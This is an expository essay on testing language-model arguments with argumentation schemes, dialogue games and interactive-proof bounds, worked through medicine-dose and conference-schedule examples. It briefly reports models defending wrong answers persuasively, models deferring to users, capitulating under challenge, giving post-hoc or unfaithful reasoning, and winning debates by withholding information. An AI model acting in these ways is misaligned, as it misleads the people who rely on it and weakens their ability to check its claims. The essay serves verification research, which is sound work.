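# Critical questioning as a check on language model arguments

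## What it means to put critical questions to a model's argument

Critical questioning is a method of testing an argument by asking about the points at which arguments of its kind tend to fail. It comes from argumentation theory, the study of how people give and assess reasons. One person argues for something, another asks a question that a good argument should be able to answer, and how well the argument holds up depends on the answer. Researchers have begun to apply the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They hope that requiring a model to back its arguments with explicit reasons will expose the unsound ones.

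Models now produce arguments that the people reading them could not have written. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give multistep derivations and audits of long schedules as examples, and start from the observation that reading such an argument does not settle whether to accept its claim. Fluency is a poor guide to whether an argument is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning problems with a model that was instructed to defend an assigned answer. When participants were not told afterwards which answers were right, a model that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them about as well as one that had always argued for the right one. In an experiment that Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human Decision-Making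 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, written explanations led people to follow a model's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

Careful readers catch some errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants often spotted inaccurate advice, though not always. But a reader who catches one error cannot know how many others they missed.

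### Schemes and their questions

In deductive logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion necessarily follows from them. Most everyday arguments only make their conclusion probable, and they usually leave some premises unstated, as Nussbaum, Dove and Putney (2023) explain in *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions*. An argument can be called unsound if it has a false premise or a step that does not support what the arguer concludes from it.

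An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument, with its premises and conclusion set out in general form. An argument is defeasible if its conclusion holds provisionally and new information can overturn it. Each scheme has critical questions about the conditions under which arguments of that pattern fail. For example, someone who takes dark clouds as a sign of rain should be ready to say how closely the two go together and whether something else would explain the clouds. In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording machine reasoning so that others can audit it, Chang and Chang (2026) describe schemes with their questions as "pre-packaged cross-examination each argument form owes".

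Argument from expert opinion deserves special attention, because a model can so easily rest its case on a source that the user has not read. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives two versions of the scheme. The older one, slightly reworded, runs:

- E is an expert in domain D.
- E asserts A.
- A lies within D.
- So it is plausible to take A as true.

The later version moves the condition that A lies within D into the premise about expertise. Walton considers arguments of this form both reasonable and risky. People need experts but also tend to trust them too much, and a clever arguer can exploit that by making anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. He advises questioning the argument rather than deciding whether to trust the person, and he provides six questions to ask.

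Suppose a parent asks a model whether a dose of a medicine is safe for a child. The model replies that it is, because a clinical guideline lists that dose. All six questions apply to this case.

| Question | General form | Put to the guideline argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | Who wrote the guideline, and what is their standing? |
| Field | Does E's expertise cover the field of A? | Do the writers have expertise in medicines for children? |
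| Opinion | What did E assert from which A follows? | What exactly does the guideline list, and for which patients? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E a reliable person? | Do the writers have a stake in selling the medicine? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree about A? | Do other guidelines give the same dose? |
| Backup evidence | Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Did anyone test the dose, and on whom? |

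In Walton's account, asking one of these questions makes an argument from expert opinion "default", meaning that its conclusion is no longer accepted until the question is adequately answered. An adequate answer restores the argument provisionally, and each question answered this way makes the argument stronger. Each question has further questions beneath it (those under expertise concern bias, honesty and conscientiousness), so a questioner who could keep asking indefinitely could keep any argument suspended. Walton reports two views of who should bear the burden of proof. Either asking the question is enough to suspend the argument, or the questioner must support the doubt with evidence. Carneades, a computer model of argumentation, assigns the burden separately for each question. The arguer must answer some questions when asked, while others have no effect until the questioner provides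 evidence. Formal dialogue games add rules of play and a commitment store, which is a public record of what each party has asserted or conceded.

Real arguments often fit a scheme badly, or fit two at once. For such cases, Nussbaum and colleagues use a short general list, taken from work by Yu and Zenker, of the ways an argument can go wrong: its terms are vague, its general premise is false, its particular premise is false, its conclusion does not follow, or there are counterarguments against it.

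### Does the guideline cover children?

The model's argument is that the dose is safe for this child because the guideline lists it. That follows only if the listing applies to children, a premise the argument leaves out. Nussbaum and colleagues recommend asking for a missing premise before rejecting an argument. Here, that means asking "does the guideline cover children?", which applies the opinion question from the table to this case.

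The model might answer that the guideline has a separate table for children, and that the table gives this dose for a child of this age and weight. That repairs the argument if the table exists. A model can describe an invented table as fluently as a real one, so someone still has to open the guideline. But the parent now has a definite statement to look up instead of a vague appeal to authority.

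If the model answers that the guideline covers only adults, the question has shown that the argument fails, because the listing doesn't apply to the child. The parent should then stop relying on the argument.

A model could also reply that leading specialists wrote the guideline and that hospitals use it widely. This would be a decent answer to the expertise question, but the parent did not ask that question, so the argument stays suspended. Or the model might apologise and declare the dose unsafe, even though the parent has offered no evidence of danger and has only asked whom the guideline covers. If the original answer was correct, this is capitulation, because the model has given up a correct answer under challenge without a good reason. The parent now has a new claim with even less support than the old one.

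An answer may also lead to another question. If the table for children is based on weight, the parent can ask which weight the model assumed. A series of questions that build on earlier answers is a cross-examination, and it can reveal a conflict between answers that each sounded fine alone.

### What a failed defence shows

If the model cannot defend its argument, the dose may be unsafe and the claim false. The dose may also be safe for reasons the model never gave. For example, the guideline may cover only adults, while trials in children support the same dose. The claim is then true, but the argument for it is bad. Or the guideline may have a table for children, and the model overlooked it or misread the question. In that case the fault is in how the model argued.

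The philosopher John Pollock, whose work Walton draws on, distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutter gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion, without showing whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer much reason to think so. The objection "The guideline covers adults only" is also an undercutter. A record of children harmed by the dose would be a rebutter, but someone would have to look for such a record, because questioning the guideline does not produce one. Jones and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a human adviser uses mistaken reasoning to persuade a participant of the correct answer. A questioner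 who exposed the mistake would have been right about the argument, but would have been wrong to conclude that the answer was false.

Poor arguing is harder to isolate, because the same model usually produces both the argument and its defence. One can check the disputed premise directly, or give the argument to another respondent and see whether they defend it better. A change of mind is also ambiguous. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to models about moral dilemmas, and they follow Walton in allowing that a retraction can be a proper response to a newly raised consideration. An exchange is pointless if the arguer never retracts or never commits to anything. A retraction should therefore be judged by whether the question gave the model a reason to change its position.

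### Stated and operative reasoning

The discussion so far has treated the argument as a text, but the text need not describe the computation inside the model that produced the answer. Many models write out a chain of thought, intermediate steps before the answer, which readers naturally take for a record of that computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the information in the user's request affects the answer through the stated steps, and unfaithful when it bypasses them. For example, a misleading hint in the request may change the answer without being mentioned in the steps.

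In the guideline case, the model may have arrived at "safe" because that dose and that medicine often appear together in its training text, and then cited the guideline because answers about medicines tend to cite one. A reason that a model gives after its verdict, and that may have played no part in producing it, is a post-hoc justification.

Even within a chain of thought, the wording of a step is weak evidence of what the step did. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by cutting the reasoning off before and after it, letting the model finish many times from each point, and comparing how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look alike, but the first did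 not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Zhang and colleagues respond by checking what an explanation says rather than how the model produced it, an approach they call verifiability without transparency. The parent's question does the same, since whether the guideline covers children does not depend on why the model mentioned it. But while a successful defence supports the claim about this child, it gives little reason to trust the model about the next one, because the check does not examine the process that will produce the next answer. Henselmans and colleagues keep content and origin distinct by questioning the reasoning that precedes a verdict separately from the justification that follows it.

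### Three roles and two errors

The questioner challenges the argument, and may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. The respondent is the model that made the argument and must answer the challenges. The judge decides, after the exchange, whether to accept the claim. One party can fill two of these roles. The parent both asks and decides, though a pharmacist might ask the questions and leave the decision to the parent. In the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one, the respondent is called the prover, and a single verifier both questions and judges.

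The roles are worth keeping separate because each can fail on its own. A questioner can miss the important question, and a judge can fail to notice that a good question got a bad answer, or decide before anyone has asked the question. *When expert opinion evidence goes wrong*, which models the arguments in a famous murder trial, warns that a jury facing conflicting experts can too easily accept a conclusion before considering the critical questions.

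Any such check can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) uses the standard technical names: a soundness error accepts a false claim, and a completeness error rejects an honest proof of a true claim. Zhang and colleagues put a limit on each:

- If the claim is false, the probability of acceptance is at most δ, whatever strategy the respondent uses.
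- If the claim is true and the respondent defends it honestly, the probability of acceptance is at least 1 − γ.

The protocol's soundness is the upper limit on how likely it is to accept a false claim, and its completeness is the lower limit on how likely it is to accept a true one. Soundness here is a property of the procedure, not of an argument. It has to hold whatever the respondent tries, but completeness only covers true claims that are argued well, because no procedure can promise to accept one that is argued badly. Rejecting a claim only means not accepting it, so a parent who rejects the guideline argument has not declared the dose unsafe.

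Either limit is easy to meet alone, since a judge can avoid accepting any falsehood by refusing everything, or avoid rejecting any truth by accepting everything. Evidence about only one of the errors can therefore mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at overriding incorrect advice, and it warns against reading the improvement as an ability to tell the two apart. The errors also have different consequences. If the parent accepts a falsehood, the child gets a harmful dose, while rejecting a truth leaves the child without a treatment that would have been safe.

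### What to ask about the questioner

Guarantees and experiments alike depend on assumptions about the party that asks the questions, and four of these need stating for any protocol.

How well someone can question an argument depends partly on what they already know. Someone unaware that children's doses differ from adults' might never think to ask whom the guideline covers. A list of critical questions makes up for some of this, since the opinion question leads even a person without medical training to ask "for which patients?" To tell whether the answer is true, that person still needs the guideline itself or knowledge of their own.

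Computation limits what a model or a fixed procedure can check, while effort and fatigue limit what a person can check. Zhang and colleagues observe that checks that take an algorithm little computation can still be hard for people: comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, but verifying a long proof in one pass may take more attention or time than a reviewer has. Similarly, a parent who has access to a two-hundred-page guideline can hardly use it late at night with a sick child.

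The questioner's incentives also affect how well it tests an argument. The same parent may be hoping for a yes and stop at the first reassuring answer. When the questioner is a model, its incentives come from its training. Chang and Chang cite work showing that models defer to users against their own evidence, and a questioner with that habit would let weak answers pass. A rival model rewarded for winning has an incentive to press hard, but also to make a good argument look bad.

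A questioner can make mistakes when carrying out a check. The parent, for example, can ask the right question and open the right document but read the adult row of the table by mistake. Classical proof theory excludes such errors because its verifier is an algorithm that executes every check exactly. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption for human reviewers. A reviewer's mistake can lead them to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Asking more questions does not necessarily solve this, since each further check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

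## What formal dialogue games guarantee, and what they require of the questioner

A chatbot doesn't have to answer the question a user asked. It can answer a related question or repeat itself at greater length, and the user has to notice. Formal dialogue games are sets of rules under which such replies don't count. They determine which moves each party may make, what each move commits the speaker to, and who is ahead at any point.

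### From challenge to obligation

Medieval scholars studied systems of this kind, but the modern work began around 1970 with the philosopher Charles Hamblin. His central notion was commitment, which means that someone who is committed to a statement must be ready to defend it when challenged. A person can be committed to a statement without believing it. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) gives the example of a suspect who pleads innocence although he knows he is guilty. A commitment store records a speaker's commitments and not their private beliefs, so the idea is easy to apply to a language model.

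Later authors tightened the rules. Jim Mackenzie's 1979 game had moves for claiming, challenging, conceding and retracting, but it let the parties exchange unrelated claims. In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe added an explicit move for giving an argument and required each party to reply to every move of the previous turn. In their game, a party could attack an argument only by challenging its premises. Prakken's game also allows counterarguments. Every move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other party, either by attacking it or by surrendering to it.

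| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | Why φ? | Concede φ | Adds φ |
| Why φ? | φ since … | Retract φ | None |
| φ since … | Why, asked of a premise; or a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion | Adds the premises and the conclusion |
| Concede φ | None | None | Adds φ |
| Retract φ | None | None | Removes φ |

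The parent's conversation about the dose might run as follows under these rules.

| Move | Model's commitment store afterwards | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model claims that the dose is safe. | Safe | Model |
| 2. The parent asks why it is safe. | Safe | Parent |
| 3. The model argues that it is safe since the guideline lists it and covers children. | Safe; listed; covers children | Model |
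| 4. The parent concedes that the guideline lists it. | No change | Model |
| 5. The parent asks why the guideline covers children. | No change | Parent |
| 6. The model retracts the statement that it does. | Safe; listed | Parent |

The last column comes from a rule that Prakken applies to every attacking move, counting the opening claim as one. A move is "in" if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. Conceding a single premise, as the parent does at move 4, does not count as surrendering to the whole argument. The party that made the opening claim is ahead as long as that claim is in. The parent's question at move 5 is unanswered, so it is in and the argument at move 3 is out. Because that argument was the answer to the question at move 2, the question is now in and the opening claim is out. The retraction at move 6 surrenders to the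 question at move 5, so that question stays in and the parent stays ahead.

Under the older convention, a dialogue ended only when one party conceded or retracted the main claim, so a stubborn party could avoid losing by arguing until the other got tired. With Prakken's running verdict, an unanswered question counts against the respondent even if the respondent never gives in.

Instead of retracting at move 6, the model could have argued that the guideline covers children since a supplement extends it to them. That would have put the model ahead again and given the parent a new premise to question. The model could not have replied that leading specialists wrote the guideline, because a "since" move must support the statement being challenged. It also could not have claimed that the dose was unsafe, because nobody may make a new claim after the opening move. But it could have retracted "the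 dose is safe" as soon as the parent asked why. The rules allow a surrender even without a good reason, so they do not prevent capitulation. Prakken relies on conventions of good play to prevent that, such as not retracting too quickly.

The parent was also lucky that the model said the guideline covers children. A "why" can only target a stated premise, and this set of moves includes none for asking about unstated premises. If the model had left that premise out, as in the original argument, the parent would have needed a counterargument, which would have required knowing, or at least suspecting, that the guideline covers adults only.

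Prakken's game requires each move to name its target, which also makes cross-examination difficult. In his example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and whether all students are away then. These questions work because the witness can't tell what the prosecutor is trying to show. Prakken counts this difficulty as a limitation of his approach.

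### Who has to bring evidence?

In the exchange above, asking "why" was enough to put the model in a losing position. Whether a critical question should have the same effect depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is disputed. Walton held in 1996 that a critical question should have this effect. Robert Pinto objected that many critical questions can be answered without any new information. For example, an arguer who is asked whether there are other ways to reach a goal might say that they can't think of any others and invite the questioner to suggest some.

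Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, accept much of this. They still let a question alone suspend the argument, but a brief answer can be enough to restore it, and the questioner must then show that the answer is inadequate. They distinguish asking a question in the weak sense, which probes the argument and needs no evidence, from asking it in the strong sense, which implies an objection, such as that a better option exists, that the questioner must support.

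Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, instead divide the questions by their content. Anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, works in the right field, made the relevant assertion and based it on evidence. The questions about expertise, field, opinion and backup evidence challenge these assumptions, and asking them is enough to weaken the argument. But a questioner who challenges the expert's trustworthiness has to produce evidence of bias, and one who challenges the expert's consistency with other experts has to say what those experts said.

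Carneades, the computer model mentioned earlier, turns this division into types of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer has to support it. An exception, such as "the expert is biased", doesn't affect the argument until someone shows that it applies. So if the parent asks whether the guideline's writers have expertise in children's medicines, the language model has to respond with support. If the parent asks whether a drug company paid them, the argument still holds unless the parent finds a payment.

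Lawyers have two theories about how much evidence is enough to defeat a presumption. Walton and Gordon describe a landlady who says she posted a letter warning a tenant about broken lights. The law presumes that a properly posted letter arrived. On the "bursting bubble" theory, the tenant can defeat that presumption with any contrary evidence, such as his own word that he checks his mail daily and never saw the letter. On the rival theory, he has to show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. Walton and Gordon prefer computer models that let the parties argue about the standard itself, rather than models that fix it in advance.

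The allocation matters a great deal when the questions are put to a language model, because a model can produce a reassuring answer to almost any question with little effort. If a brief answer is enough to restore the argument, then once the model replies "yes, the guideline covers children", the parent has to show that the answer is wrong. The parent is better off under Carneades, where a questioned assumption needs support and the model's say-so might not meet the standard of proof. But requiring the respondent to support every answer to the questioner's satisfaction would bring back the problem of endless questioning.

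Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, regard satisfactory answers to the critical questions as individually necessary for a good argument but not jointly sufficient. The questions cover the common ways in which arguments of a given type fail, so an argument can survive all of them and still fail in an uncommon way.

### When an attack is itself attacked

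An objection that defeats an argument may itself be defeated by another objection. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments survive. His method ignores the content of the arguments and uses only a graph, in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another.

The grounded semantics is the most cautious way of reading such a graph. We accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject every argument those attack. This may leave other arguments with no remaining attackers, so we repeat both steps until nothing changes. For a set of arguments S, let F(S) be the set of arguments whose every attacker is attacked by some member of S. If the graph is finite, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, yields the set of accepted arguments, called the grounded extension.

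Take four arguments about the dose:

- a: the dose is safe, because the guideline lists it.
- b: the guideline covers adults only (attacks a).
- c: a supplement extends the guideline to children (attacks b).
- d: the publisher withdrew the supplement (attacks c).

| Arguments found so far | Accepted | Verdict on a |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | Accepted |
| a, b | b | Rejected |
| a, b, c | c, a | Accepted |
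| a, b, c, d | d, b | Rejected |

In the last row, F applied to the empty set gives {d}, because nothing attacks d. Applying F again adds b, because d defeats b's only attacker, c. A third application adds nothing, so a stays out.

Better-informed questioners are not always closer to the right answer, because the verdict reverses each time someone finds another attack. A parent who knows only that the guideline covers adults reaches the same verdict as one who knows all four arguments. A parent who has also read the supplement, but not the notice withdrawing it, reaches the opposite verdict.

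Grounded semantics leaves some arguments neither accepted nor rejected. For example, if two guidelines of equal standing recommend incompatible doses, the arguments for those doses attack each other and neither is accepted. A questioner can therefore block a claim by finding one equally strong argument against it, without showing that the claim is false.

### What a win shows

The grounded verdict can also be worked out through a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts forward the argument in dispute, and the players then take turns, each having to defeat the other's last argument. A player who cannot move loses. The argument is justified if the proponent has a winning strategy, which means a successful reply to every attack the opponent could make, to every attack on that reply, and so on.

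Logicians had already used this idea to explain deduction. In the dialogical logic of Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, rules of attack and defence give logical words such as "and" and "or" their meaning. Someone who asserts "A and B" must defend whichever part the challenger picks, while someone who asserts "A or B" may choose which part to defend. A sentence is logically valid if its defender can win however the challenger plays. These games test what follows from fixed premises, whereas in a persuasion dialogue the parties bring in new information as they go.

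A single win is much weaker evidence than a winning strategy. When only a, b and c have been put forward, the model beats a parent who has never heard of the withdrawal. It has no winning strategy once d is available, because it has no answer to d. The record of the conversation is the same whether d doesn't exist or the parent failed to find it.

Prakken's main theorem relates the running verdict in his dialogues to the grounded semantics. Under certain conditions, the proponent is ahead exactly when the dialogue contains an argument for the claim that is justified by the information defended in it. Defended information excludes premises that someone has retracted or failed to support when challenged. Soundness means that the proponent is ahead only if the dialogue contains such a justified argument. The converse, that the proponent is ahead whenever it contains one, is what Prakken calls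 fairness and logicians would usually call completeness. Neither property involves probabilities, unlike the limits on error in the theory of interactive proofs.

The guarantee holds only if the dialogue is finite and free of surrenders, because a party can lose by conceding something it could have contested. The parties must also have made every relevant counterargument that follows from what either of them has said, which Prakken admits is "quite a strong property". Otherwise, a party can lose by overlooking an available argument.

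Suppose the model mentions in its first argument that the child weighs 15 kilograms. The parent objects that the guideline covers only adults, and the model replies that a supplement extends it to children above 20 kilograms. The parent can now object that the supplement doesn't cover this child. Both figures came from the model, so the objection requires no outside knowledge, but the parent has to remember the first figure when the second comes up. If they don't, the model's argument stands even though its own statements undermine it.

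The parent might also notice the mismatch a few moves later. Prakken shows that protocols can be unfair if they forbid players to return to earlier moves, because an argument may become available only after the chance to make it has gone. Looser protocols avoid this problem but allow more digression. Under all of these protocols, the theorem covers only the information that came up in the dialogue. If nobody mentions the publisher's notice, the model can win a perfectly played game even though the guideline does not support the dose.

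### Choosing what to reveal

Even a knowledgeable questioner has to decide how much of that knowledge to use. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) studies games in which both players know the facts, but each has private rules for drawing conclusions from them. When a player uses a private rule, it becomes public and the other player can build on it.

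In a courtroom exchange taken from earlier work, a prosecutor says that the accused's ID card was found near the scene of a murder. The accused replies that someone had stolen the card, and later adds that he was at "facility A" at the time. But facility A admits nobody without an ID card, so he could not have been there if his card had been stolen. The prosecutor could make this attack only after the accused had volunteered the alibi, and mentioning the entry rule first might have kept him from offering it.

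A player can lose by revealing too much or too little. In one of the small examples, a player wants to establish b and can get there directly from a known fact, or by a longer route through c. The direct route wins, whereas the longer one makes c public and lets the opponent apply a private rule to use c in a case against b. In another example, the direct route alone loses because the opponent can establish c independently, and the player has to use every available rule to block it.

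Governatori and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete, in general, to decide whether any selection of a player's private rules would win the current turn. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. In this game, checking a move takes time proportional to the size of the theory. A player with 30 private rules has more than a billion selections to consider, and trying them all soon becomes impractical as the number of rules grows.

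This result covers the worst case, and a parent with two facts can just try the possibilities. It also concerns a game in which the opponent has to prove the opposite claim, so it applies to questioners who argue back with their own evidence, but not directly to those who only ask "why". Questioners who argue back can't count on an efficient way to choose what to say. More computing power helps them, but a respondent with a lot of computing power may then have the advantage.

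Much of the difficulty comes from secrecy. If both players know all the rules, each can compute the answer and the game ends in one move. Secrecy can also change who wins. In another example, the proponent proves her claim only if she withholds part of what she knows. A respondent can therefore win by withholding information while following the rules of the game.

### Opposing without obstructing

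A good questioner needs to look for faults in an argument but be willing to let it succeed. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes this role in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), which treats a mathematical proof as a dialogue between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Prover wants to show that a conclusion follows from premises. The Skeptic grants the premises for the sake of argument, then asks why a step follows or looks for a counterexample, a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not.

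The Skeptic opposes the Prover, because a proof that nobody tries to break might hide a gap. They also cooperate, in that the Skeptic lets good steps pass and the Prover makes the steps clear enough to examine, not just hard to refute. Both want a correct proof that people can follow. On this account, a model that defers to users makes a poor Skeptic because it stops trying to break the proof. So does a rival that cares only about winning, since it won't let good steps pass.

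Rules can enforce some of that cooperation. Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of how two people should argue to resolve a difference of opinion reasonably, has rules that bind the critic as well as the defender. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) turns part of the theory into a small game. The critic may doubt the content of an argument, or doubt that it supports the conclusion, and no player may make exactly the same move twice. Once the defender has met both challenges, the critic has nothing left to ask and must accept.

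That stops obstruction, but only in a game that allows a single argument and no counterarguments. Obstruction is harder to prevent when arguments are longer. Prakken forbids repeating the same reply to the same move, and his strictest protocol also requires every attack to change who is ahead. But what he calls a "filibustering" player can keep challenging the premises of each new argument. Each challenge may change who is ahead, so even the strictest protocol allows it. Someone outside the game then has to end the exchange.

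### Which faults the rules catch

Hamblin's interest in dialogue games grew out of his work on fallacies. He complained that logic textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't, which left out many familiar examples. "We should go to Poznań because our destination should be Poznań" is valid in most systems of logic, but it gives nobody a reason to go. If fallacies are instead defined as breaches of the rules of discussion, a dialogue game can forbid them.

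Visser, Budzynska and Reed (2017), in *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies*, built a playable game on this principle, using the pragma-dialectical rules. It blocks several kinds of misconduct:

- **Shifting the claim.** A player who says that Dundee is very interesting cannot defend only the weaker claim that it has some interest.
- **Arguing in a circle.** A player cannot offer the disputed statement as the reason for itself.
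- **Suppressing criticism.** The critic always has the chance to doubt both the reason and its support for the claim, so threats cannot take that chance away.
- **Disowning an implicit premise.** By making an argument, the defender openly commits to the link between reason and claim, and cannot deny it later.
- **Treating a failed defence as disproof.** When the defender gives up the claim, the game ends without committing anyone to its opposite.

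The last of these would stop the parent from concluding that the dose is dangerous merely because the model argued badly for it. The game only partly covers circular reasoning. Its rule compares the reason with the claim as stated, so a model that rewords the claim might get past it. The game does not cover straw men. It also misses hasty generalisations and false analogies, because detecting them requires argumentation schemes, which Visser and colleagues had not yet added.

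False premises are a deeper problem, because the rules cover what the players say and accept, not whether it is true. When the critic doubts a premise in the 2014 game, the defender checks whether both players agreed on it as a starting point before the game began. If the parent and the model both started from the mistaken assumption that the guideline covers children, the premise is accepted. If the guideline does cover children but this isn't an agreed starting point, the defender has to withdraw the argument. Letting the players consult sources would help only as far as those sources were correct.

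Visser and colleagues' example shows how much can depend on the starting points. The players debate whether Britain should disarm, and both begin the game committed to the statement that there is no moral case for using nuclear weapons.

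## Accepting a claim after passed checks when the questioner can err

The rules of a dialogue game determine who is ahead, but unlike the theory of interactive proofs, they don't limit the chance that the winning claim is false. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners ask questions at crucial points. In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has only a modest amount. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only its own coin tosses, because the prover can't prepare answers to questions it can't predict.

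One of their examples uses remainders. A number is a quadratic residue modulo 7 if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by 7. Leaving out zero, the residues are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a residue. The verifier secretly picks a random number, squares it, tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the result by 3, and sends the remainder. The prover must say how the coin landed. This claim is true, so the prover can tell, because multiplying by 3 turns 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 6 and 5, none of which is a residue. If the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a residue, the verifier multiplies by 2 instead, which turns 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 4 and 1. The prover sees a random residue either way and can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier could check the claim alone when the modulus is 7, but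 nobody knows an efficient way to do so when it is a large number whose factors are unknown.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) treats a conversation with a model as an interactive proof but assumes an idealised human verifier. Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow both kinds of failure and work out what remains of the guarantee.

### A fixed claim and a limited number of questions

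In the running example, an organiser asks a model for a conference schedule. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts. For this to be true, the records must show that all speakers and rooms are free when their sessions take place, and sessions that overlap must have different speakers and different rooms. The claim, the schedule and the records stay the same throughout the review. If the model corrects the schedule, a new review begins.

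Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. She then asks questions one at a time, up to a round budget T that reflects her attention and fatigue. She picks each question by a rule, her challenge policy, which can involve chance or depend on earlier answers. The policy is limited to questions she is in a position to ask. She can't challenge a premise the model hasn't stated, and she has no use for a calculation she can't check. She keeps a private record of which requirements she has drawn and how each check turned out.

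Some questions only ask for clarification. If the organiser asks why the model put two sessions next to each other, the answer may help her decide where to look next. But even a good answer doesn't count towards acceptance, and the question uses up a round. A question counts as evidence only if it leads to a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the model answers.

Random choice provides that chance here. In each evidence round, the organiser draws one requirement from her list, asks the model for the relevant records and time comparison, and checks the answer against the original records. Suppose she draws the requirement that a speaker called Lee has no overlapping sessions. Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and his panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so the check fails whatever explanation the model gives. Under this standard, an answer supports the claim only if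 it belongs to a check that could have failed. This is stricter than Walton's standard, under which every adequate answer strengthens an argument.

### How passed checks add up

Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly. If the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates at least one, a random draw finds a violation at least one time in 20, so q is 19/20, or 0.95. Let c be a lower limit on the chance that she carries out a check correctly. A false claim fails whenever she does the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

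q′ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q′. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is again the limit on false acceptance. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds before the evidence reaches the threshold.

This keeps false acceptance below δ for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to profit from fair or unfavourable bets. Treat the evidence as the gambler's money. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the money by 1/q′ with probability at most q′, and otherwise the gambler loses everything. The average after a check is at most q′ × (1/q′) = 1 times the amount before it. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because with a higher chance, stopping at 20 would leave more than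 1 on average. The limit still holds if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far, because the bound q′ has to hold at every point in the conversation and for every answer the model could give. It also holds if the organiser stops early, as long as she accepts only at the threshold.

Evidence of 20 does not make the claim 95% likely to be true. Suppose a model produces 1,000 schedules and 900 of them have conflicts. An organiser with δ = 0.05 might accept 45 of those 900. Even if she also accepts all 100 good schedules, nearly a third of the schedules she accepts have conflicts.

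A true claim must pass every round until the evidence reaches the threshold. Let a be a lower limit on the chance that an honest model's answer is truthful, checkable and sufficient to pass if the organiser does her part. The claim then passes a round with probability at least a × c. If the threshold takes K passes and the budget allows K rounds, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over those rounds. Neither this result nor the limit on false acceptance requires the rounds to be independent.

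The first bound assumes that every human mistake leads to accepting a false claim, and the second assumes that every mistake leads to rejecting a true one. Actual error rates may therefore be lower than either bound implies.

### Twenty requirements and one conflict

A small schedule shows how quickly these products shrink. The figures below are calculated from the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, who do not work through this case. The list has 20 requirements, a bad schedule violates one of them, δ is 0.05, and the model always answers adequately.

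| Chance of a correct check (c) | Limit on a false pass (q′) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 59 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.95005 | 59 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.9505 | 60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 66 | 0.001 |

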